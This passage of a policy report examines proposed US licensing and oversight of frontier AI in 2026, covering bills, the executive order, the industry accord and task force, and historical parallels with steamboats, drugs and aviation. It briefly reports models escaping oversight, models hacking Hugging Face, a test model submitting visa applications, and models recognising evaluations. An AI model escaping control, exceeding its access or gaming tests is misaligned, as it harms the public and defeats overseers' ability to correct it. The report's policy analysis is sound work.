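Developers also use new models internally before selling them, often to write software or do research. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for independent evaluation before internal as well as external deployment. They cited incidents in which models had escaped human oversight. A licence required only for public release would not cover a model that escapes from the developer's own network during internal use.

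### The bills in Congress

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff had praised the idea of independent monitors working inside AI companies in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). His bill relies on independent verification organisations for testing, and so does the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that sets no binding federal safety standards.

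The SAFE AI Act draft would have government evaluators work inside the companies and test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues rate this draft the strongest of the three bills.

| Arrangement | Who tests | When officials can stop a release | If officials do nothing |
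|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Whenever they withhold approval | The model stays unreleased |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | When a model seems unacceptably dangerous | The developer can apparently release a model that meets the standards |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | On an imminent risk above the casualty or damage threshold | The developer may release the model |
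| June 2026 executive order | Federal agencies | Officially never | The developer may release the model |

Only the MONITOR Act requires a licence in the strict sense, meaning that officials must approve a model before its release. Under the other arrangements, a model can be released unless officials find a reason to intervene. A shortage of staff therefore delays release under the MONITOR Act but makes intervention less likely under the others.

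The SAFE AI Act draft also goes beyond individual models: it would let CAISI limit how fast companies' AI capabilities grow, or the inputs to development, and require set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The worry is that models that design their successors could improve faster than anyone can test them. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the government to support international work on ways to pace such development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

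A limit on inputs would be easier to enforce than one on capabilities. If CAISI let a developer double the computing power of its largest training run once a year, inspectors could check compliance against the developer's data-centre records. But better training methods might make models improve much faster than computing power grows. A limit on capabilities would address the danger more directly, but it would require tests that measure progress reliably and that developers could not easily train their models to pass.

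If the new Congress passed the SAFE AI Act draft in March 2027, most of its measures would take effect 18 months later, in September 2028. The secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost at once, so for more than a year the secretary could halt models before the standards and evaluators were in place.

### Licensing without a statute

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers would voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial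 Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes this as a rejection of an "FDA for AI", a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. It adds that the order still builds the benchmark a mandatory system would need.

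Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what foreigners may buy or use, against Anthropic's two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. An online service cannot easily check every user's nationality, so a ban on foreigners can shut out everyone. Both models were unavailable from 12 June until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026).

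The Center for American Progress calls the result an emerging system of de facto licensing. The description fits these three models, since an official objection was enough to keep each of them from the public. But under an ordinary licensing law, applicants know what they must prove. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found that the administration had still not published its framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. Nobody outside the government can say whether the 19-day withdrawal prevented an attack or only inconvenienced customers.

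### Steamboats: a certificate, then a test

The first American attempt to license a dangerous machine failed because the licence meant very little. High-pressure steam engines made boats fast and cheap, but their boilers sometimes burst. In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing well over a hundred people. That July, Congress required every steamboat to have a licence, which depended on certificates from hull and boiler inspectors.

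District judges appointed the inspectors, and the boat's owner paid them $5 for each inspection. The Act required them to certify that a boiler was sound, but it set no test or maximum pressure. It also required owners to hire skilled engineers without defining skill. The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia had used federal money to experiment on boilers for years and had published its findings and a proposed law in 1836, but Congress used little of this work.

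Boilers kept bursting. Between 1841 and 1848 about 70 explosions on American vessels killed some 625 people, and the years after that were worse.

The Steamboat Act of August 1852 filled most of the gaps. Inspectors had to test each boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure, so a boiler meant to run at 110 pounds per square inch had to hold 165. The Act set standards for boiler iron and required a safety valve that the crew could not tamper with. Engineers and pilots needed personal licences, which inspectors could revoke. Nine supervising inspectors, appointed by the president, met every year to update the rules.

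Explosions on the western rivers killed about 1,155 people from 1848 to 1852, and about 224 from 1854 to 1858. That is a fall of four-fifths, but it exaggerates the effect of the law, because 1850 to 1852 were unusually bad years. The yearly average was about 45 deaths after the Act. From 1841 to 1848 it had been about 78 for the whole country:

(78 − 45) ÷ 78 = 42%

Even this comparison is rough. The later figure leaves out the eastern waters, which makes the fall look larger, but river traffic was busier in the 1850s, which makes it look smaller. Railways were also starting to draw passengers away from steamboats. Still, explosions became much less common soon after inspectors began tests meant to prevent them, and the 1838 certificates had produced no such fall.

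*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* lists the steamboat Acts of 1838, 1852 and 1871 among regulations that failed to prevent harm. This seems too harsh on the 1852 Act, though that Act did have serious gaps. It exempted freight boats, tugs and ferries until Congress extended the rules in 1871. In April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis and killed well over a thousand people, most of them soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps. Inspectors had passed the boat two weeks earlier. After the inspection, a mechanic hurriedly patched a boiler, and officers loaded about 2,100 people onto a boat licensed for 376.

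An AI model can also change after approval, for example when a developer adds new tools or a customer retrains it. The AI bills contain no equivalent to the licensing of engineers, although such licensing might suit the people who decide how much freedom an AI agent has in a hospital or a power company.

### Medicines: poison, proof and delay

In 1937 the Massengill company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a liquid, so its chemist dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not its safety, and no law required a safety test. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration could seize the bottles only because the label said "elixir", which wrongly implied that the product contained alcohol.

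A law Congress passed in June 1938 required manufacturers to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but let them sell it after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was thin. Each time she found the application incomplete, the company had to submit more, and the 60 days started again. She was still asking for evidence in late 1961, when doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, but there were fewer than 20 known cases in the United States, mostly from samples the company had given to doctors.

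The 1938 law therefore stopped thalidomide from going on sale, but only because a determined official extended a weak deadline. In October 1962 Congress changed the default so that no new drug could go on sale until the FDA approved it, and required companies to prove that their drugs worked. Of about 3,400 products that had entered the market under the old law, the FDA eventually judged more than 1,000 ineffective.

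The new requirements probably also slowed the introduction of useful drugs. Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs fell from about 42 a year before the law to 16 a year after it. The number also fell in other countries. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas found that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain during the 1960s. If the American decline would otherwise have matched the British one, the law roughly halved research productivity. Britain introduced its own voluntary safety review in 1964, so the comparison may understate the effect of regulation.

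Beta-blockers, which protect people who have had heart attacks, are the usual example of deadly delay. The FDA first approved one for that use in 1981 and said it could save thousands of lives a year. British doctors had already been prescribing beta-blockers widely for years. But one of them, practolol, damaged patients' eyes and sometimes the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it in the mid-1970s. American patients went without the benefits of the class but were spared the injuries from practolol.

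From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and reviews became much faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster access had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that later proved unsafe had caused the loss of at most 56,000. Much of the earlier delay had therefore come from a lack of staff, which a government can fix without abandoning licensing. Rushing reviews is also risky. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later, though the FDA disputed their data.

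### Weighing a wrong approval against a delay

A review is worthwhile if the harm it prevents is greater, on average, than the benefit it postpones:

value of review = (chance the model is dangerous × chance the review catches it × harm) − cost of delay

Suppose a safe new model would bring its users $500 million a month in benefits beyond those of the model it replaces. A dangerous one would cause $100 billion of damage, and the review catches half of the dangerous models. If the chance of danger is 1%, a 30-day review just breaks even:

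(1% × 50% × $100bn) − $0.5bn = 0

The table applies the same calculation to the three review periods that people debated before the June order. The calculation assumes that a longer review catches no more than a shorter one, which biases the comparison against longer reviews.

| Chance the model is dangerous | 14 days | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −$0.18bn | −$0.45bn | −$1.45bn |
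| 1% | +$0.27bn | 0 | −$1.0bn |
| 5% | +$2.27bn | +$2.0bn | +$1.0bn |

Whether a review is worthwhile depends mainly on the chance that a model is dangerous. At 0.1%, every review costs more than it saves, even a 14-day review that catches every dangerous model. At 5%, every review saves more than it costs, and a 30-day review would break even if it caught only one dangerous model in ten. The length of the review matters most near 1%. Changing the expected damage has the same effect as changing the probability, so people who expect much larger disasters should accept a review at much lower odds.

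Trials on a few thousand patients can give a reasonable idea of a new drug's risk. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe that way, and informed people's estimates differ by more than the range in the table. But testing can narrow the disagreement about a particular model. This is a reason to give every frontier model a short first review, and a longer one only if the results look bad.

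The sum leaves out safe models that a regulator wrongly refuses. Regulators could make this mistake often, because they have more to fear from approving a dangerous model than from refusing a safe one. In drug regulation, for example, victims of an approved drug can testify before Congress, while people who might have been saved by a delayed one usually don't know it.

### Permits that can be cut back

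A regulator can allow release in stages instead of choosing between a ban and an unlimited release. California issues separate permits for testing driverless cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and deploying them to the public. A company needs further permission from another state agency to carry paying passengers. Each stage exposes more people to the car, and the company must report collisions along the way.

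California can also move a company back a stage. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information, but Cruise could still test with safety drivers. California imposed a narrower restriction in November 2026, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* in Fortune (2026). It barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered an area closed for construction, but let them continue on city streets.

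A licence for AI could allow use in similar stages, first within the developer, then by selected companies, and then by the public. The limited release of GPT-5.6 resembled the second stage, but it had no published conditions for moving to the third. A regulator could also withdraw a single ability, for example by letting an agent write code but not run it on outside systems.

Staged permits work best against frequent, visible failures. A fleet of self-driving cars soon has enough minor crashes to show whether it drives well. Similarly, a month of limited release would show whether an AI agent often deletes the wrong files. It would reveal little about whether the model could help a terrorist, because the selected companies probably don't employ anyone who would use it that way. Tests before release matter more for that danger.

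### Objections to licensing

#### There is no agreed test

No test for AI is as simple as pumping water into a boiler to see whether it holds pressure. Evaluators can show that a model can break into a network, but a failed attempt may only mean that they gave it poor instructions or too little time, or that it recognised the test. A licence that certified a model as "safe" would probably repeat the mistake of the 1838 US steamboat law, which required inspectors to certify boilers without specifying how to test them.

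A narrower licence is more realistic. It could require a developer to run specified tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons, give evaluators full access, and show that the model's safeguards withstand determined attempts to break them. The supervising inspectors of 1852 revised their rules every year, and AI tests would need revising more often. If the tests fail to catch most dangerous models, the case for making every developer wait for the results is weak.

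#### Open-weight and foreign models

Nobody can recall published weights, so a licence has to come before publication. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication if they are applied at the right chokepoints. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin 2026) argues that a series of rulings has left the US federal government a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Courts have not settled whether weights count as speech under the First Amendment, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle 2026) advises Congress to build speech protections into any licensing system anyway.

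An American licensing requirement would not bind a Chinese developer that publishes its model's weights from China. This is a large gap, since the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) describes Chinese companies as the global default for open weights. Congress could forbid American cloud companies to host unlicensed models, which would stop many businesses from using them, but a criminal could still run one on his own computers.

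Licensing could still give hospitals and power companies time to repair the weaknesses that a dangerous new model exposes. If American models reach a dangerous ability six months before open Chinese ones, these organisations would have up to six months. The benefit depends on the length of that lead and on whether they use the time.

#### Advantage to incumbents

The cost of applying for a licence could burden small companies more than large ones. If an application costs $20 million, it takes 0.2% of the yearly revenue of a company with $10 billion in sales, but 20% for a company with $100 million. Drug regulation seems to have had a similar effect. In a 1990 study, Thomas found that FDA rules had badly damaged research productivity at small drug companies, while the largest ones lost little and gained sales because they faced fewer competitors.

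Lawmakers can exempt small developers. A House draft of June 2026 would cover only developers with revenues above $50 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That is a tenth of the threshold for most duties under California's SB 53. But a small company can build a dangerous model, and a revenue exemption would let it release that model without a licence. It may be better for the government to pay for small applicants' tests, so that every dangerous model gets the same scrutiny. The tests would cost little compared with training a frontier model.

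#### Political misuse

Officials who can block a product can use that power to punish critics or help friends. In *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute worries about the government's growing role in choosing the "trusted partners" that see a model first. Early access is valuable, so companies that aren't chosen are at a disadvantage to competitors that are. In *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, an online discussion, a commenter complains that most employees of AI companies lack the security clearance to read the rules that apply to their work.

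The government stopped Anthropic's models without a licensing law, so refusing to pass one would not prevent it from stopping others. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, criticises the June order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. A statute could make officials publish their standards, give written reasons by a deadline, and defend them in court.

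Courts can overturn a licensing decision made for political reasons, but a case from drug approval shows how long this can take. In December 2011 the US health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the FDA's decision to let girls under 17 buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. In April 2013 a federal judge, who could compare her decision with the scientific findings of the FDA's own staff, found that she had acted for political reasons and ordered the agency to lift the restriction. Many AI models would be out of date after a 16-month delay.

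## What kind of body should oversee AI developers?

A licensing law needs somebody to test the models and decide on licenses, and rules on audits or incident reports need somebody to enforce them. The candidates include a White House task force, an office in the Commerce Department, an association run by the companies and a new federal agency. Five features matter most in comparing them.

1. **Legal powers.** Some bodies can demand documents, order changes and impose fines, while others can only ask.
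2. **Independence from ministers.** Officials whom a president or minister can dismiss at will are less likely to act against that person's allies.
3. **Independence from industry.** This depends on who pays the staff and auditors, and on where they hope to work next.
4. **Technical staff.** The body needs people who can test a frontier model themselves and notice when a developer's tests are weak.
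5. **Access.** Even excellent staff can do little without unreleased models, test results and logs.

If an oversight body is weak in one respect, its strengths in others can be wasted. The Massachusetts railway commission had specialists but could not give orders, and the Interstate Commerce Commission went 19 years without a clear power to set rates.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

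Six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, the two largest cloud companies, did not sign it.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the main promises. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and make sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team and then an external auditor will check that this monitoring works. A committee of independent directors will receive reports from all of them.

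Internal checks help only if somebody with authority acts on what they find. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff's security concerns months before its models hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A board committee might have heard those concerns sooner, but a company's directors also answer to investors, who may want fast releases.

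President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and the venture capitalist David Sacks, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it until about 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that it is also building a system for companies to report hacks, breaches and other problems. Its first case involved an Anthropic model that submitted visa applications during a test.

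The task force is not independent of the president, and its members are busy senior officials who will have to borrow technical staff from elsewhere. It may not be independent of the industry either. Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The task force has no safeguard against favours to OpenAI, though the donation does not prove that there will be any.

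On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) gives in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Due by | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Its own safety-monitoring team |
| 31 December 2026 | A contract with an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | A public roadmap, with dates, for building technical controls |
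| 31 January 2027 | Minimum company standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | If possible, a first compliance review by independent directors |

### If a company misses a deadline

Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that missing a date carries no penalty. Meeting every date may not mean much either, because the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work and the companies write the minimum standards themselves. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies only "will aim" to hold the board review.

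Other laws could still cover some failures. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, and has often done so over broken privacy promises. A developer that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor would risk legal action, but one that was a month late and admitted it probably would not. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice-chair of the task force, so his agency would be enforcing dates he helped agree on. In California, SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If a company included its audit promise in that framework, the state could enforce the promise.

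The administration can also hurt a company by other means, as it did in June when it used export controls against Anthropic, so the companies may take the dates seriously. But nobody can predict what would happen to a company that missed one, and a company on good terms with the president might face no consequences.

### Can the industry regulate itself?

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves questions open. Self-regulation has worked in some industries and failed in others.

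American chemical companies adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster in India damaged the whole industry's reputation. It had codes of conduct but, in its first decade, no outside checks or serious penalties. In a study published in 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared factories owned by members with factories owned by non-members. Members improved their environmental performance no faster than non-members, and probably more slowly.

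Nuclear power companies set up a stricter body in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations sends inspectors to grade each plant. Bad grades raise a plant's insurance costs, and a federal regulator can step in if the owner ignores them. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer during the 1980s, but the regulator was also tightening its own rules then, so the institute was not the only possible cause.

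The six AI companies may soon have a similar body. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* expects the task force to let them form a self-regulatory organisation, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. That organisation is harder for a few firms to control because it has thousands of members and a board with public-interest directors. Stockbrokers cannot simply leave it, and a federal agency must approve most of its rules. An AI version would start with only six members, so the paper proposes adding hospitals, banks and public-interest groups that could take complaints to a government overseer. Without that overseer, the AI body would resemble Responsible Care more than the nuclear institute.

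### The revised FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with co-sponsors from both parties. The original bill set duties according to a developer's size, including risk-management plans, independent audits and reports of serious incidents (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). After the Hugging Face hack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

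The revised bill would create an oversight office in the Commerce Department, guarantee evaluators access and provide for corrective orders to developers. Developers would also have to report near misses, meaning events that could have caused serious harm but did not.

Guaranteed access would be a large change because CAISI currently sees models before release under voluntary agreements, which EY dates to May 2026. The review under the June executive order is also voluntary, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes. A developer unhappy with a critical evaluation could stop cooperating.

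The corrective orders may be weaker than they appear, because the bill sets no binding federal safety standards. The office would probably have to judge each developer against its own plan, which would encourage developers to write vague ones. Another concern is that the Commerce Department's main job is to promote American business, and the president can fire its secretary at any time.

By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes it first.

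The table compares the main American designs with the European Union's AI Office, which gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026.

| Design | Legal powers | Independence from ministers | Independence from industry | Technical staff | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accord and task force | None of its own | None | Low; companies choose their auditors | Borrowed | Voluntary |
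| CAISI today | None over releases | Low | Moderate; public staff, but it relies on goodwill | Specialist but small | Voluntary |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Corrective orders | Low | Depends on who chooses and pays the evaluators | Office staff and outside evaluators | Guaranteed for evaluators |
| Industry body | Only what members accept, unless Congress adds more | High | Low | Potentially strong | Depends on members |
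| EU AI Office | Can demand documents, test models and impose fines | Low; part of the European Commission | Fairly high; publicly funded | Specialist | Legal right |
| New US agency | Whatever Congress grants | Limited | Depends on its funding and hiring rules | Would have to be built | Whatever Congress grants |

### A new agency or the existing ones?

Supporters of a new agency argue that each existing regulator sees only part of how AI is built and used. The Food and Drug Administration can examine an AI model that reads X-rays, and aviation regulators can examine one that flies a plane, but both may be built on the same frontier model, and neither agency supervises its training. A single agency could collect all the incident reports and spot a fault that appears in hospitals one month and banks the next. Specialists are scarce, and a single agency would need only one team of them. Congress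 could also make safety its only purpose.

Existing agencies know their own industries. A medical regulator understands what happens when a diagnosis is wrong, which a general AI agency would have to learn. Existing agencies can also act sooner, because new ones take time to set up. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and it opened a year later, even though it took over staff and powers from older agencies. An agency that oversees one industry may be easier for that industry to influence than one that oversees many.

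These arguments are mostly about different things. Existing regulators are better placed to control how hospitals, banks and airlines use AI. None of them is clearly suited to supervising training, internal use and security at AI developers, so that job needs a specialist body. It could grow out of CAISI, which already has some of the staff it would need.

Since the Supreme Court's ruling of June 2026, Congress can't count on protecting an agency's leaders from dismissal, so a new agency would not automatically be more independent than an office in the Commerce Department. Congress could instead require evaluators to publish their main findings, without details useful to attackers, before a political appointee decides what to do. The appointee could still ignore a bad result, but the public would know about it.

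### How regulators come to serve the industry

George Stigler's 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation* argued that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A government can give companies things they can't get for themselves, such as subsidies, fixed prices or barriers to new competitors. In return, the companies provide votes, campaign money and jobs.

Established companies tend to win disputes over regulation because their gains are concentrated. If a rule keeps out new AI companies and costs 100 million customers $2 a year each, five established companies share $200 million a year. Each company can spend millions on lobbyists and still profit, but few customers will write a letter to save $2.

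Stigler tested the idea on state weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s. States with many farm trucks, whose owners wanted to carry heavy loads, tended to allow heavier trucks. So did states where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. His earlier electricity study with Claire Friedland provided weaker support because it contained an arithmetic error.

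Critics accept that capture happens but doubt that it is the normal result. Richard Posner complained in 1974 that the theory did not predict which industries would succeed in capturing their regulators. Sam Peltzman extended it in 1976 to include voters, whom politicians can't ignore, so in his version companies rarely get everything they want. Soon afterwards, Congress removed most of the price and entry controls on airlines and trucking, although most truckers and many airlines wanted to keep them. The political scientist James Q. Wilson pointed to laws that impose costs on a few companies to benefit a scattered public. One example is the car safety Act of 1966, which passed after Ralph Nader and a scandal drew the public's attention.

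Daniel Carpenter and David Moss require more proof in their 2013 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Anyone who alleges capture should show what the public interest required, how policy moved away from it, and that the industry deliberately caused the change. By that test, a meeting between officials and AI executives is weak evidence. A standard that only the six signatories could afford to meet would be much stronger, especially if it did little for safety.

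Most American states pay for a public advocate to argue against electricity companies in price cases. In the early 1990s, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed giving public-interest groups access to everything the regulator sees and the same power to sue. Such access is harder to give with AI because test results can reveal trade secrets or help attackers, so these groups might need security-cleared experts. But secrecy also makes weak decisions harder to challenge. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups, asked the president to publish his system for reviewing models.

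Rules on where officials may work next are the hardest safeguard to get right. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners approved more applications from firms that later hired them. But strict rules can drive away people with technical skills. In September 2026 the Federal Trade Commission dropped a rule that made former staff seek clearance before working on certain matters. Its *Rules of Practice* (2026) explains that the rule had made it harder to hire economists and technologists. The government-wide restrictions still apply. This problem would be worse for an AI regulator, since the companies it oversees employ most of the people who know how to test a frontier model. Higher pay and a short, paid break before joining a developer would probably hurt recruitment less than a long ban.

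### Auditors whom companies choose and pay

The accord lets each company hire its own auditor. This gives auditors a reason to be lenient, because they may lose a client if they report bad news.

Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy for the same problem in Gujarat, a state in western India. Factories there had to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution and reported it to the state regulator. The team's 2013 study, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, covered 473 factories over two years. A random draw put 233 of them into a new system and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system made several changes at once:

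- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, so the factory could not reward or punish them.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements soon after each visit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors in the old system reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the figure was 59% in independent measurements. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, which suggests that the auditors made them up. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and were more honest in the new one, so the difference came from the incentives rather than a better choice of firms. Factories in the new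 system also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest ones cut it most.

The experiment can't fully separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements. The factories also had a reason to care about honest reports, because the regulator could shut them down or cut off their electricity. Under the AI accord, by contrast, honest audits would go to a company's own directors, who could decide to do nothing.

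A similar system for AI developers is possible, but random assignment would be less useful because there are only six signatories and few capable auditors, some of whom already work for one of the companies. A public body could still choose from a list of qualified auditors, excluding any with a conflict of interest. It could pay the chosen auditors from a fee on developers and rotate them every few years.

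Repeat checks should transfer more easily. Suppose an audit has 50 tests, the auditor has falsified five of them, and CAISI repeats ten at random. The chance that CAISI picks none of the five is:

(40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ÷ (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) ≈ 31%

CAISI would therefore catch the auditor about 69% of the time while doing a fifth of the work. But CAISI can't tell whether the auditor asked the wrong questions by repeating the same tests, and this is a bigger danger with AI than with smoke. Anyone with the right instrument can measure a chimney's true level of soot, whereas two honest teams may disagree about whether a model would help an attacker. CAISI would therefore also have to run its own tests.

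### Should regulators investigate their own failures?

A regulator that has approved a model has a reason to blame somebody else when the model causes harm. A similar conflict of interest arose in American aviation in 1935, when an airliner crashed in Missouri and killed Senator Bronson Cutting. The Commerce Department's aviation bureau, which also ran the radio beacons that guided planes, blamed the airline, but a Senate committee blamed the bureau, partly for its faulty navigation aids. Congress set up a separate Air Safety Board in 1938, though President Roosevelt merged it into a larger agency two years later.

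The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) dates from 1967, and Congress moved it out of the Transportation Department in 1975. It has its own investigators and can demand evidence, but it can't fine an airline or change a rule. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes the rules, must respond to the NTSB's recommendations within 90 days. Lawyers can't use the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which makes companies somewhat more willing to cooperate.

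Investigators can recommend safety changes, but they can't make a regulator adopt them. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed. The crew landed safely. The NTSB recommended changes to the door and the floor, but the FAA accepted the manufacturer's promise to deal with the problem voluntarily. In March 1974 the same kind of door failed on another DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. But the board's recommendations were on record, so everyone could see what the FAA had failed to do.

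Nobody has measured how many lives the separation saved. Better engines, radar and training made flying much safer over the same decades, and no comparable country had all of these while letting its regulator investigate itself throughout. The argument for separate investigators rests mainly on the conflict of interest and on cases like these.

The DC-10 over Windsor was a near miss, the kind of event that developers would have to report under the revised FRONTIER Act. Near misses are much more common than disasters, so they give investigators more to learn from, but people are reluctant to admit them. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew misread an instruction and almost hit a mountain near Washington. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing 92 people. The FAA then set up a confidential reporting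 system and let NASA run it, because pilots did not trust the FAA, which could take away their licences. Pilots who promptly report an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty.

The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force began by warning companies that "delayed notification" and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". This threat may speed up reports of incidents that outsiders would discover anyway, such as visa applications from a test model, but it could delay reports of a near miss that only one engineer has noticed. A better rule would punish companies that hide incidents and go easier on those that report them quickly, while leaving victims free to sue.

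After a serious incident, the law should require developers to keep the exact version of the model, its instructions and its logs, and to let investigators rerun the model. These requirements matter more for AI than for aviation, where wreckage stays where it falls, because a developer can retrain a model or delete its logs within hours.

A separate AI investigation board would compete with the regulator for the same few specialists. In its early years, it could have perhaps a dozen permanent staff and the right to borrow evaluators who had not worked on the model it was investigating. It should not report to the official who cleared the model, so under the FRONTIER Act it would need to be outside the Commerce Department.

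## Can AI be taxed, and what would the tax be for?

Oversight bodies can make AI models safer without changing who gets the profits or who pays when jobs disappear. Lawmakers who want to change that have mostly proposed taxes. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options from a fee on data centres' water to a tax on layoffs. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel object that people started debating which tax to choose before anyone had settled what a tax should achieve.

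### Four purposes

A tax on AI can charge companies for harm they do to other people, slow automation so that workers have more time to adjust, give the public part of unusually large profits, or replace the income tax that governments lose if wages shrink. These aims often conflict. A tax high enough to stop companies from using AI would raise little money, and a tax on profits gives data centre operators no reason to use cleaner electricity.

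The best-known proposals of 2026 come from Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren and from Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat.

| Purpose | Tax that suits it | Closest proposal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
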